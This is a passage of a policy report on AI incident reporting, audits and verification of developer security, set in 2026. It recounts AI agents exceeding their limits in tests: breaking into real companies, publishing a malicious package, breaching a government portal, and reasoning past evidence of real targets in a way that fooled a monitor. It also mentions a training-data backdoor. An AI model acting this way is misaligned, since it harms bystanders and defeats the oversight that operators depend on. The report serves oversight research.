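Before sharing, the company must remove personal information it knows is unrelated to the threat. The liability protection covers only the sharing, so customers can still sue over the breach itself. It runs until 11 December 2026, and banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend it through 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*).

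The Act suits attacks from outside better than failures by a developer's own agents. If an agent broke into another company through a software flaw, a description of the flaw would probably qualify for protection. But other developers would learn most from an account of why training led the agent to do this, and it is much less clear that the Act covers such an account. Even for ordinary software flaws, the law is unsettled in places. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* advises companies thinking of joining Gold Eagle, the government's clearinghouse for such flaws, to consider how the clearinghouse will handle liability and confidentiality.

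### The decline of Automated Indicator Sharing

Legal protection has not been enough to keep companies sharing. Under the 2015 Act, the Department of Homeland Security set up Automated Indicator Sharing, a free service that passes machine-readable warnings, called indicators, between participants' computers. One participant's system might send out the address of a malicious server, which the others could block within minutes.

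The department's inspector general reported in September 2024 that the number of participants had fallen from 304 in 2020 to 135 in 2022, and that the number of indicators they shared had fallen by 93 per cent over the same period. CISA, the agency that runs the service, blamed the fall in volume mainly on one federal agency, which had stopped contributing because of unspecified security concerns. CISA also had no strategy for recruiting or keeping contributors. The volume later recovered, but a follow-up audit in 2025 found that a few contributors supplied most of it.

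The Act's protections applied throughout the decline, so fear of lawsuits probably wasn't the main cause. Participants could receive everyone else's indicators without contributing any, as in the example of the six developers. Earlier audits had also found that many indicators came with too little context to be useful. A security team that receives only an address can't tell who is using it or what to do besides block it.

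The number of indicators is also a poor measure of such a service's value, because a computer can produce a million in a day and one detailed account of a break-in may be more useful than all of them.

### Why pilots report to NASA

American aviation has had much more success with detailed accounts. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier a United crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

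The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded in 1975 with a programme for reporting such mistakes. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the FAA had NASA, which has no power over pilots, run the programme instead. The FAA still pays for it, and it is now called the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

A pilot who climbs above her assigned altitude can report the mistake to NASA. Former pilots and air traffic controllers read the report, usually within three working days, and may phone her for more detail. If they see an urgent hazard, they alert the FAA or the airport without naming her. They then date-stamp the part of the form with her name on it, return it to her, and put an anonymous version of the report in a public database.

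The stamped slip is valuable to her. If the FAA learns of the mistake some other way, it can still record a violation, but it won't fine her or suspend her licence, provided that she:

- reported within ten days;
- didn't break the rule deliberately;
- has had no other violation in the past five years.

The immunity doesn't cover crimes or accidents, so pilots can't use a report to escape responsibility for a crash. But they do have a personal reason to report mistakes that might lead to one.

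NASA received roughly 400 reports a month in the system's early years and around 9,000 a month by 2019. The total has passed two million, and NASA says it has never revealed a reporter's identity. Online forms and airlines' own reporting programmes, which forward many reports to NASA, account for some of the growth. The number of reports can't be used to judge whether flying has become safer, since people may be making more mistakes or just reporting more of them.

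Pilots have a stronger incentive to report near misses than AI developers do. A pilot who reports one protects her own licence, while her airline or the airport bears most of the embarrassment and the expense of fixing the problem. A developer that reports a near miss bears both itself. Limited immunity would still help, but only if the developer faced a penalty it wanted to avoid. The United States has few laws on AI security, so its government has little punishment to waive.

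### How the 2026 agent incidents came out

The attack on Hugging Face became public quickly because the victim noticed it. OpenAI's agents carried out the attack between 11 and 13 July 2026, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, the company worked out only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, so it couldn't have reported its role before then.

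Anthropic's announcement came two weeks after Hugging Face's. Anadolu Agency reported that on 30 July Anthropic disclosed break-ins at three organisations during security tests that dated back to April. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that the attack on Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to look again at its old tests. In early August, Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* reported that Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, had also found models from both companies engaging in potentially harmful activity against real people and organisations.

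TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* gives longer delays for other incidents. Its author helps run Mitiga, which sells security services to potential victims, so the figures need some caution.

| Incident | What followed | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face, 11 to 13 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | 3 days after it ended |
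| Anthropic's models break into three organisations, from April | Anthropic discloses the break-ins | 3 to 4 months for the earliest |
| OpenAI's agents breach Australia's Medicare portal | OpenAI notifies Australia | 84 days |
| Google's Gemini breaches three companies in May | Google confirms the breach | About 4 months |
| An Anthropic model sends police in Philadelphia a false tip, 18 July | The incident comes to light | 72 days |

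A developer can disclose a breach late because it waited to report it or because it was slow to discover it. If OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach within a week, it left Australia uninformed for eleven more weeks. If it found out on the eighty-third day, it told Australia promptly but had monitored its agents badly. A reporting rule could help with the first problem but would do little about the second. To tell which occurred, an investigator needs the date the developer discovered the breach, as well as the dates of the breach and the notice.

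Delay also harms the victim's own investigation. TechRadar notes that organisations typically keep security logs for 90 days. On that schedule, Australian investigators would have had six days to save the earliest records of the breach, and the three companies in the Google case might already have lost theirs.

TechRadar counts roughly 30 incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October. The author's own tally of company reports and other documented cases is over 80. About half of the incidents reached an outside party. The total is probably higher, because a victim can expose a break-in, but nobody outside the company sees an agent that tried to get access, was blocked and gave up.

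### AI-ISAC and SAFE

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called on the Department of Homeland Security to set up an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) for AI. The centre apparently hasn't opened, since Banerjee and Aarne were still recommending in 2026 that the department establish it. They want frontier developers and national security agencies to warn each other about threats. For example, a developer could report an attempt to poison its training data and learn from the agencies that a foreign intelligence service was behind it.

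They count misaligned agents among the possible attackers, so an AI-ISAC could in principle accept reports about a developer's own agents too. But developers might hesitate, because the Department of Homeland Security, which runs the centre, would also enforce any reporting duties Congress places on them. CISA, part of the department, is already writing such a rule for critical infrastructure.

On 4 August more than 120 technology organisations in an alliance led by the chip maker Nvidia proposed a different arrangement, called the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software, is helping to develop it. Companies would report incidents and near misses in confidence, and reviewers would examine the models, tools, monitoring and staff decisions involved. SAFE could then publish tests and detection rules for other companies to run on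 their own systems.

Krell of Suzu Labs, quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, expects near misses to be the most valuable reports, because companies never publish them. For example, an agent might find an unused password and try it on a system outside its task. If the login fails, nobody is harmed and the company has no software flaw to fix. But if the company reported the attempt, SAFE could test whether other companies' agents also try an unused password when they find one.

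Under SAFE's draft principles, its governance would be independent and no single company could control the findings. That matters because the leading sponsor sells chips to most of the companies that might report. The organisers say SAFE will respect existing legal duties and focus on learning instead of blame. But a private exchange's promise of confidentiality can't stop a court from demanding a report or a regulator from acting on one, except where the 2015 Act applies. In August SAFE was still a draft open to proposals, and its organisers had not yet shown that companies would use it.

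### The October practices

In October, NIST, NSA and CISA went further with *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for developers that train or test highly capable agents. The agencies write "super intelligence" throughout because, as ExecutiveGov explains, a recent executive order made it the official term for artificial intelligence.

They define a control incident as an event in which an agent, without being instructed to, takes significant actions that breach limits its operator has set. A near miss is an event that didn't become an incident but created a foreseeable risk of one. A control incident is defined by its source, the AI system, while an ordinary cybersecurity incident is defined by its target, a computer system. A single break-in by an AI system can therefore be a control incident for the developer and a cybersecurity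 incident for the victim.

The definition leaves some awkward cases. The agencies treat an agent as instructed if an attacker hijacked it or planted a backdoor in it, so the sabotage that most worries Banerjee and Aarne wouldn't mainly count as a control incident. Anthropic's tests are harder to classify. TechRadar reports that the operators had told the models they were attacking targets in an offline simulation, but a misunderstanding with an outside evaluator had left the test machines connected to the internet. A developer could argue that the models had followed instructions, but the agencies list exploiting a misconfiguration caused by human error among their examples of control incidents.

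In its own press release, the NSA (2026) described incidents more narrowly, referring to actions with real-world impacts outside the user's intent. The joint definition also covers incidents that stay entirely inside the company. A developer that followed the press release might not report an agent that switched off its own monitor but affected nobody else.

The last three practices deal with reporting. According to the National Law Review, developers should notify the security teams of everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including those it passed through on the way to its target, and give them timelines and transcripts. Developers should also meet their legal reporting duties, then voluntarily report incidents and near misses to the NSA and to CAISSI, NIST's AI testing centre. Those reports should explain which systems the agent entered and why it acted as it did. Finally, developers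 should share details with the public where appropriate and, as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, "as early as feasible".

If OpenAI had followed these practices, Australia should have heard about the Medicare breach soon after OpenAI did. But the agencies set no deadline for voluntary reports and offer no new legal protection to companies that send them. A developer that follows the advice may even increase its legal risk, because it would preserve the agent's reasoning, save every action that its controls rejected, and write a report on what went wrong. A victim's lawyers might use all of this against the developer. The agencies don't address whether legal privilege would cover these records, and the National Law Review suggests that companies have their lawyers direct such investigations.

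The same article predicts that courts will treat the practices as a benchmark for reasonable conduct. If they do, companies that ignore the practices would also face legal risk, which would give them more reason to follow the practices even though they are voluntary.

### Who would receive the reports

The table sets the three designs beside the aviation system. The entries for AI-ISAC and SAFE are tentative, because neither has settled its rules.

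| Scheme | Who receives reports | What protects the reporter | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation Safety Reporting System | NASA | Anonymity, and immunity from penalties for most honest mistakes | NASA, without names |
| AI-ISAC | A centre set up through the Department of Homeland Security | Probably anonymity, and the 2015 Act for threat information | Probably the centre, within limits the reporter sets |
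| SAFE | An independently governed exchange | A promise of confidentiality | SAFE, as tests and guidance |
| October practices | Affected parties; CISA and law enforcement where the law requires; CAISSI and the NSA by choice | No new protection | The developer |

None of the three AI designs offers companies both a legal benefit for reporting and a trusted recipient with no power over them. The October practices most resemble the FAA's failed programme of 1975. Under Executive Order 14409, a developer that reports a near miss to the NSA is admitting it to the agency that will judge its next model. CAISSI has no power to punish, but it belongs to the Commerce Department, which controls exports. Many companies would be more comfortable reporting to SAFE, but it couldn't offer immunity or check whether members had left anything out.

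Whoever receives the reports will also need them in a comparable form. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* describes a May workshop where more than 400 participants discussed common formats and how to preserve evidence better. An AI system may behave differently when an investigator repeats the same conditions, so a report without the original logs may be impossible to check. NIST now plans a standing community to exchange lessons from incidents, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

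American law could require companies to report the most serious events. A 2022 law will require critical infrastructure operators to report substantial cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours. However, MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) reports that the rule implementing the law was still awaiting White House approval on 11 November. The final rule will determine which organisations are covered. The Vanguard USA mentions a Senate bill that would set the same deadline for large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon.

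The government's AI task force has discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). Victims' reports would be a useful check on developers. If a bank reported an intrusion by an AI agent and no developer had reported losing control of one, investigators would know to ask developers whether the agent was theirs.

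In aviation, airlines must report accidents to federal investigators, and pilots can report near misses to NASA in confidence. A similar system for AI would require developers to disclose any incident that reached someone else's systems, because the victim needs to know. It would offer confidentiality and limited immunity for near misses that stayed inside the company. Developers would then have a reason to claim that an incident had stayed internal, so someone else would need access to the logs to check.

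The aviation system also takes reports from individuals, without their employers' agreement. An AI engineer who saw colleagues approve exports of model weights without reading the requests could describe the practice even if her managers preferred silence. But NASA's promise protects a pilot mainly from the FAA, while the engineer would mostly fear her own employer, particularly after OpenAI's dismissals in October. She would need legal protection against being fired. Removing her name from the report might not hide her identity, because so few people work on each system.

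## Can outsiders check security without weakening it?

An outsider needs to see a developer's logs to check whether it has reported every incident, and its defences to check whether a single employee could copy its model weights. But everyone with that access gives a thief another way in.

Suppose 30 employees can reach the weights, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of leaking them, perhaps through a bribe or a stolen password. The chance of at least one leak in a year is about 3 per cent (1 − 0.999³⁰). Giving ten auditors the same access raises it to about 4 per cent. But if the auditors find the forgotten backup program from the earlier example, which let 500 people copy the weights, the audit cuts the risk from about 39 per cent to 4 per cent. If they find nothing, the audit provides some reassurance but adds a percentage point of risk. They could avoid most of that extra risk,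 because auditors rarely need to be able to copy the weights.

Developers worry most about the information an auditor keeps after the audit. Someone who has read how a company trains its models will remember it if she later works for a rival. An auditor with several clients keeps notes on all their defences, so a spy might learn more by breaking into her office than into any one developer's. Her report also lists faults that a thief could exploit until the developer fixes them.

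Auditors respond that a developer's description of its own defences is poor evidence. In the earlier example, the documents mentioned neither the batch approvals nor the backup program, and the auditor found them only by talking to staff and testing the system. A foreign intelligence service will look for the same faults whether or not the developer allows an audit. If the developer alone decides what is sensitive, it can also withhold findings that are merely embarrassing.

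Both sides have a point, depending on the kind of information. A developer reveals very little by stating how many people can access its weights, but it has much better reasons to keep its network layout and training methods secret.

### Limiting what a checker can take away

A developer can let outsiders read its records under escort and on company devices, as OpenAI did in the pilot review of its monitoring system. Visitors can still spot contradictions and ask staff about them, but the developer chooses which records to put on the devices and could alter the access log before the visit.

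Publishing hashes of the log, as described earlier, would reveal any later edits to the log but wouldn't show that it was accurate to begin with.

Gekker and colleagues suggest stricter vetting for AI staff. The same vetting could cover auditors, which would make them less likely to be spies, but an honest auditor can still lose a password or set up a test badly.

Redaction keeps secrets the auditor has seen from reaching the public. Readers can better judge a redacted report if the auditor is allowed to describe what the developer removed, as METR is at Anthropic.

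The table applies these methods, and attestation by hardware, to the claim that no single employee can copy the weights.

| Method | What it can show | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised reading | The rules and logs agree with what staff say | Whether the developer left a system out |
| Vetted staff | Nothing alone, but a developer may give vetted people deeper access | Whether they will make mistakes |
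| Redacted report | An outsider saw the evidence and reached a conclusion | Whether the missing passages would change a reader's mind |
| Published hash | Nobody has altered the record since publication | Whether the record was ever true |
| Attestation | Which software is handling the weights on a particular machine | Whether that software is secure, and where other copies are |

### How attestation works

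Confidential computing uses processors that keep a program and its data encrypted in memory, so that even the machine's administrator can't read them. In Gekker and colleagues' agenda, experts ranked its use for weights, code and data fourth in importance. It also helps with verification because the processor can prove to an outsider which program it has loaded.

Suppose a bank wants to confirm that the model answering its questions is the one an auditor tested. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, describe a system that could do this. In simplified form, with the hashes shortened to four characters, it works like this:

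1. A server loads a program whose code is public into the protected part of its memory. The processor measures the program by calculating its hash, 7c1e.
2. The program creates a pair of keys, a public one that locks data and a private one that unlocks it, and keeps the private key inside the protected memory. The processor signs a statement containing 7c1e and the public key. The secret it signs with never leaves the chip.
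3. The developer checks the signature against the chip maker's records and compares 7c1e with the approved value. Anyone can calculate that value from the public code. If a technician had added a line that saves the weights to a disk, the hash would be different and the developer would stop here.
4. The developer sends the weights in encrypted form. It locks the key to them with the program's public key, so only that program can open them.
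5. The program calculates the hash of the weights, b42f, and refuses to run unless it matches the hash of the model the auditor tested. Each answer to the bank comes with a signed statement that model b42f produced it.

The bank has now confirmed which model it is using without seeing the weights. The auditor can run her test in the same way, without holding the weights. She sends her questions encrypted, and only the score comes out, signed and tied to b42f. The developer never sees the questions, so it can't train the model to pass.

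The fourth step could also help with the claim about the lone employee. If a developer stores its weights only in encrypted form and releases the key only to approved programs, an administrator who copies the files can't read them. The auditor has to ask who can add a program to the approved list. If one engineer can do it alone, she can approve a program that exports the weights, and the claim is false.

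The prototype that Schnabl and colleagues built was far from ready for frontier models. It ran a compressed version of a small open model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, on general-purpose processors. It produced fewer than two tokens a second, compared with 202 on a graphics chip without the protection. Each 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12, about 48 times as much. The paper's introduction gives a ratio of 21.7, but in its detailed results that figure compares the graphics chip with unprotected general-purpose processors. Schnabl and colleagues expect graphics chips with built-in protection to reduce the overhead to about five times. In 2025 they wrote that this protection didn't work across several chips at once, and a frontier model needs many.

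More recent papers disagree about how practical the method is. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) says that limited memory and slower performance make it impractical to run large models entirely inside protected hardware. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) is more hopeful, citing a commercial service on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft runs a language model there in protected hardware and publishes a policy listing the approved versions of the model, its software and its standing instructions. A customer can check the service against that list, much as the bank does in the example.

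### Trusting the chip maker

The bank no longer has to trust the server's administrator, but it has to trust the company that made the processor. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026) explain in *AMD SEV-SNP* that a customer relies on AMD to have built no hidden way into the chip, to keep its master keys safe and to write firmware, the chip's built-in software, without serious flaws. Researchers have already used firmware flaws in the first generation of these chips to extract the secret behind their signatures. Someone with that secret could forge a statement that program 7c1e was running when it wasn't.

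Another weakness is physical access. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two attacks, disclosed in 2025, in which an attacker extracts secrets by fitting a device between a server and its memory. A guarded data centre resists such attacks better because the attacker has to reach the server first. This doesn't help much if the outsider suspects the developer and the developer runs the data centre. The two sides would then need a host they both trust, or seals that the developer can't open unnoticed.

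Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on hardware from several makers, so that each reader can choose which signature to trust. A forger would then have to defeat every maker's chips to fool everyone. But the weights would also be on every type of chip, so a thief could steal them by defeating any one type.

Even a genuine signature proves only which program and weights the processor loaded. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code repositories that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. According to Banerjee and Aarne, this gave users a way around the model's safeguards. R1's weights would still match their hash, because the backdoor was already in them when DeepSeek finished training. An auditor still has to test the model and examine its training data.

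### Six layers of verification

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) ask in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* how rival states could check each other's large AI projects without exposing their secrets. They interviewed 18 experts for this RAND working paper, which had not been formally peer reviewed. An inspector has to establish that a developer described its declared computing accurately and did no undeclared computing. Baker and colleagues propose six ways to gather evidence, which they call layers.

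| Layer | How it would work | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Features built into AI chips | Chips record what they run, for confidential analysis | Unsolved technical problems; some chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted copy the traffic between chips and compare it with the declared work | Nobody has yet shown that a tap's data can rule out hidden work |
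| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar sensors show whether the declared work accounts for all the computing | Needs sensors, and separate trusted computers to rerun samples |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through a protected channel | Those involved may be few and loyal |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and compare their answers | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies collect their own evidence | Others can't easily verify it |

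For example, a developer might declare a training run that should use 60 per cent of a data centre's capacity. If power meter readings suggest that the chips were 90 per cent busy, the developer has to explain the extra 30 percentage points.

The last three layers need no new technology, and a whistleblower programme could start soonest. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the first three layers until researchers make substantial progress. They call for funding, attempts to break the designs, and pilots. Companies could volunteer for the pilots or run them with government AI institutes.

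Combining layers makes cheating harder because each layer has different weaknesses. If each layer misses 40 per cent of violations and their failures are independent, the three personnel layers together miss 6.4 per cent (0.4³), and all six layers miss 0.4 per cent. But failures may not be independent. Five loyal engineers who keep a secret from a whistleblower programme will probably also keep it in interviews, so combining those two layers may help less than combining either with a power meter.

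The layers must also be secure. A network tap has access to a developer's most valuable data, so Baker and colleagues want both sides to vet it and to limit what it can send out. Their scheme is limited to projects that use thousands of chips for months, so it would not cover a thief who ran a stolen model on a few servers. A body concerned with theft could borrow some of the methods but would still need to check the developer's access controls.

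### When the tester causes the breach

Outside testers can also endanger people who have no connection with the developer. In 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into real systems during tests run by Irregular, the security company whose staff helped write Gekker and colleagues' agenda.

In these cybersecurity tests, a model must break into a simulated network and find a hidden piece of information. As in many government tests, the developer reduces the model's usual safeguards. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, an outside evaluator, left Anthropic tests that were meant to be offline connected to the internet. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), neither company had noticed the open connection.

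For one scenario, Irregular had invented a company name that happened to match a real website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated company, attacked the real one instead, and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another scenario, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it in about an hour.

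In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three incidents. In August it found a fourth, from January 2026, in transcripts the first search had missed. The faulty arrangement had therefore gone unnoticed for about half a year.

Irregular and Anthropic describe the scope of the fault differently. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces it to "a single evaluation scenario", whereas Anthropic writes that each of its first three incidents involved a different scenario. Both agree that models had internet access by mistake, but it is unclear how many of Irregular's tests were affected. Martin (2026) reports in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that in early August the company wouldn't say whether the fault had affected other clients. Google's case became public only in September.

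Irregular says it found no evidence that anyone breached its customers' systems or leaked their data. By its account, the tests harmed bystanders but exposed none of the developers' secrets. The tests also show a drawback of developers using the same specialist, since one supplier's mistake affected four of them at once.

Keeping tests in-house wouldn't remove the risk, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from one of the company's own tests. Britain's government-run AI Security Institute also had trouble in a test that began on 25 July, in which it deliberately gave models internet access. OpenAI (2026) reports that the institute counted 19 events in which models went beyond the permitted scope, two of them involving an OpenAI model. The institute's tests had a similar weakness to Irregular's, but its security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days into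 the test, and staff contained the activity within about an hour.

Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, reads the Irregular cases as mainly a failure to manage a supplier. Anthropic first took a similar view but partly revised it in a later assessment, concluding that its models had explained away strong evidence that they were on the real internet. When its researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer evidence, the model still went ahead unless the evidence was unambiguous. The open connection made the break-ins possible, but a more cautious model might have stopped. Testers can't count on that caution, because the tests are partly meant to find out how a new model behaves.

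### New rules for testers

Anthropic stopped outside cyber tests of its unreleased models after the incidents. It resumed them once it had written practices for testers who use those models with reduced cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists what it has asked them to do:

- Run tests without internet access by default, and check before every test that the connection is closed.
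- Have the model try to escape from the test environment first, under close supervision and ideally inside a second closed environment.
- Confirm that the task has a solution, because models that can't reach their target tend to look elsewhere.
- Tell the model what it must not do. "You should not access the internet" is an instruction, while "You do not have internet access" is a claim that may turn out to be false.
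- Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic as it works, and end the test if it goes out of bounds.

Irregular disabled the faulty test, added manual reviews and set up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment. It also plans to recheck invented names before each run, since someone may register a matching website at any time. In August, OpenAI promised to review how it agrees on the scope of outside tests, approves internet access and learns of incidents.

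Some of these measures make tests less realistic. Irregular argues that a test sometimes needs internet access because real attackers have it, and because a model that looks harmless in an isolated test environment may be dangerous outside it. Anthropic still allows such access in some cases, if it and the tester can reliably detect and stop a model that acts outside the test's limits.

Monitoring is also difficult because a model in a hacking test is supposed to behave like an attacker. Irregular says the break-ins occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, often after hundreds of steps. It also says it usually has only two or three days to finish a set of tests. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour seen in the incidents. But another monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning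 led it to treat the targets as simulated.

The SC Media column *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* proposes that every test leave a record of its configuration. If a tester discovers a fault three months later, it could use the record to tell each client whether their tests were affected. Attestation could supply part of this record by having the processor sign a hash of the test environment at the start of each run. But the processor would sign the hash whether or not the environment had an open internet connection, so someone would still have to check the connection.

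## Can the checker stay independent?

Irregular makes its money by testing models for the companies that build them. Like most auditors, it may lose business if it gives a customer bad news. A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat measured how much this conflict of interest can distort an auditor's findings, and how much a different arrangement helps.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

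Since 1996, a court order has required highly polluting plants in Gujarat to have a yearly outside audit. The auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the plant's air and wastewater, and reports to the state's pollution control board. Under the original system, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. As safeguards, no audit firm could serve a plant for more than three years in a row, and the board could disqualify auditors who filed false reports.

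The prices suggest that the safeguards weren't working. A proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees (roughly $800), but plants paid 24,000 on average, and some said they could buy a report for 10,000. At that price, an auditor probably hadn't taken all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board to test a reform on 473 plants around the state's two largest cities. They chose about half the plants at random and changed four things for two years:

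- Each plant had to use an auditor whom the researchers picked at random.
- A common pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the engineers' earned more. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

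The engineers also rechecked some plants audited under the old rules, whose auditors didn't expect it. For particles in boiler smoke, the auditors had reported 7 per cent of these plants above the legal limit, but the engineers found 59 per cent above it. The auditors had reported 73 per cent just under the limit, where a plant passes without looking suspiciously clean. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

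The reform cut such false readings by about 80 per cent. This improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors, because some audit firms worked under both sets of rules in the same season and reported higher pollution at the plants under the new rules.

The plants' emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation is the typical spread of readings around their average), which J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* gives as 28 per cent. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this fall. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, it shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

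Nearly all the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The board's penalties probably explain this. The board threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 per cent of cases where a plant exceeded the limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where it exceeded the limit by less than half. Accurate audits changed behaviour mainly where a penalty was likely to follow.

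Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test the four changes separately, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the bonuses began, which suggests that paying for accuracy helped. They also argue that the changes depend on one another. Without rechecks, for example, an auditor could take the higher fee and still invent the readings.

Gujarat adopted only part of the reform. Since 2015, software has assigned auditors at random and the auditors have earned a fixed fee, but 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) found that the board had not introduced the on-site rechecks. Officials gave no reason, and 3ie suggests that a shortage of money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors, may have prevented them. The changes Gujarat did adopt had to wait three years for court approval. Regulators in two other states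 studied the reform and kept their old rules, under which plants certify themselves.

### Target's certificate

The payment card industry's security checks resemble Gujarat's old system. Card companies require businesses that handle more than a million card transactions a year to pass an audit against a common standard, PCI DSS. The business hires its own assessor from those the industry's standards council has approved.

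The American retailer Target passed its payment card security assessment in September 2013. Its finance chief, John Mulligan, told senators in his *Written Testimony* (2014) that the company had met about 300 requirements. On 12 November, intruders entered Target's network with a password stolen from a refrigeration contractor. They installed software on the cash registers to copy customers' card data, and took details of about 40 million cards and personal information on up to 70 million people. Target found out a month later, when the Justice Department called. By the time the Congressional Research Service published *The Target and Other Financial Data Breaches*, the breach had cost the company $248 million.

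The Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), a staff report based on published accounts, lists several failures. The contractor had poor security, Target didn't act on automatic warnings about the intruders' software, and it apparently hadn't isolated the most sensitive parts of its network. Mulligan confirmed that security staff had seen and evaluated some of the intruders' activity. An assessor can check that a company has a warning system, but can't guarantee that its staff will respond well to a warning two months later.

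The assessment's scope was a larger problem. The assessor had certified only the part of the network that handled card data, but the intruders probably entered through a supplier billing system. Excluding that system makes sense only if nobody can reach the registers from it. Days after the breach, Target hired Verizon to test this. KrebsOnSecurity (2015), which obtained the confidential results, reports that nothing stopped an intruder inside the network from reaching every register in every store.

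Under the standard, an assessor who excludes part of a network should confirm that the separation works. Unless Target's network changed a lot in three months, the assessor probably missed a serious fault. That suggests a lack of skill or effort as well as narrow scope.

The Senate staff didn't examine how Target chose or paid the assessor, so it is unknown whether the assessor also lacked independence. Two banks sued Target and the security company Trustwave, which had told Target that Target complied, according to Fox Business' *Banks Drop Data-Breach Suit Against Target, Trustwave*. American Banker's *Green Bank Withdraws Suit Against Trustwave, Target* reports that Trustwave's chief executive denied that the company had provided data security services to Target. The banks dropped the case within about a week, so no court decided whether an assessor should pay for a bad certificate. Digital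 Transactions called attempts to hold an assessor liable rare.

The FTC (2016), the American consumer protection agency, later ordered nine other assessors to explain how they worked. According to Data Protection Report (2016), its questions covered how they bid for business, how they staffed the work and what share of clients they passed. The last question is also worth asking AI auditors. A high pass rate may reflect good clients, but it can also mean that an auditor is passing clients that should fail. In Gujarat, auditors passed 93 per cent of plants on boiler smoke when most were breaking the limit.

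### Boeing's engineers and the 737 MAX

American law lets the Federal Aviation Administration delegate much of its checking to employees of aircraft makers. Boeing paid about 1,500 employees to confirm, on the FAA's behalf, that Boeing's designs met the rules. The FAA office that supervised them had a little over 40 staff.

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, a faulty sensor sent wrong readings to a program called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control. During development, Boeing had increased how far MCAS could move the horizontal tail at a time, from 0.6 degrees to 2.5.

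The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of aviation authorities from ten jurisdictions, reported in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently. Boeing had spread the relevant information across separate documents, and nobody had evaluated the program as a complete system. The panel also saw signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on its employees who acted for the FAA.

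In September 2020 the majority staff of the House transportation committee went further and found that some of these employees had failed to pass important information to the FAA. In 2013 one of them had accepted Boeing's plan to present MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, which Boeing expected to reduce scrutiny and pilot training. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

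Independence, scope and skill all failed in the certification of Boeing's MAX, and each failure made the others worse. The FAA delegated work partly because it lacked enough specialists, and its own staff knew less about the aircraft as it delegated more. According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, the FAA initially delegated 28 of 87 certification plans for the MAX to Boeing, and by late 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91.

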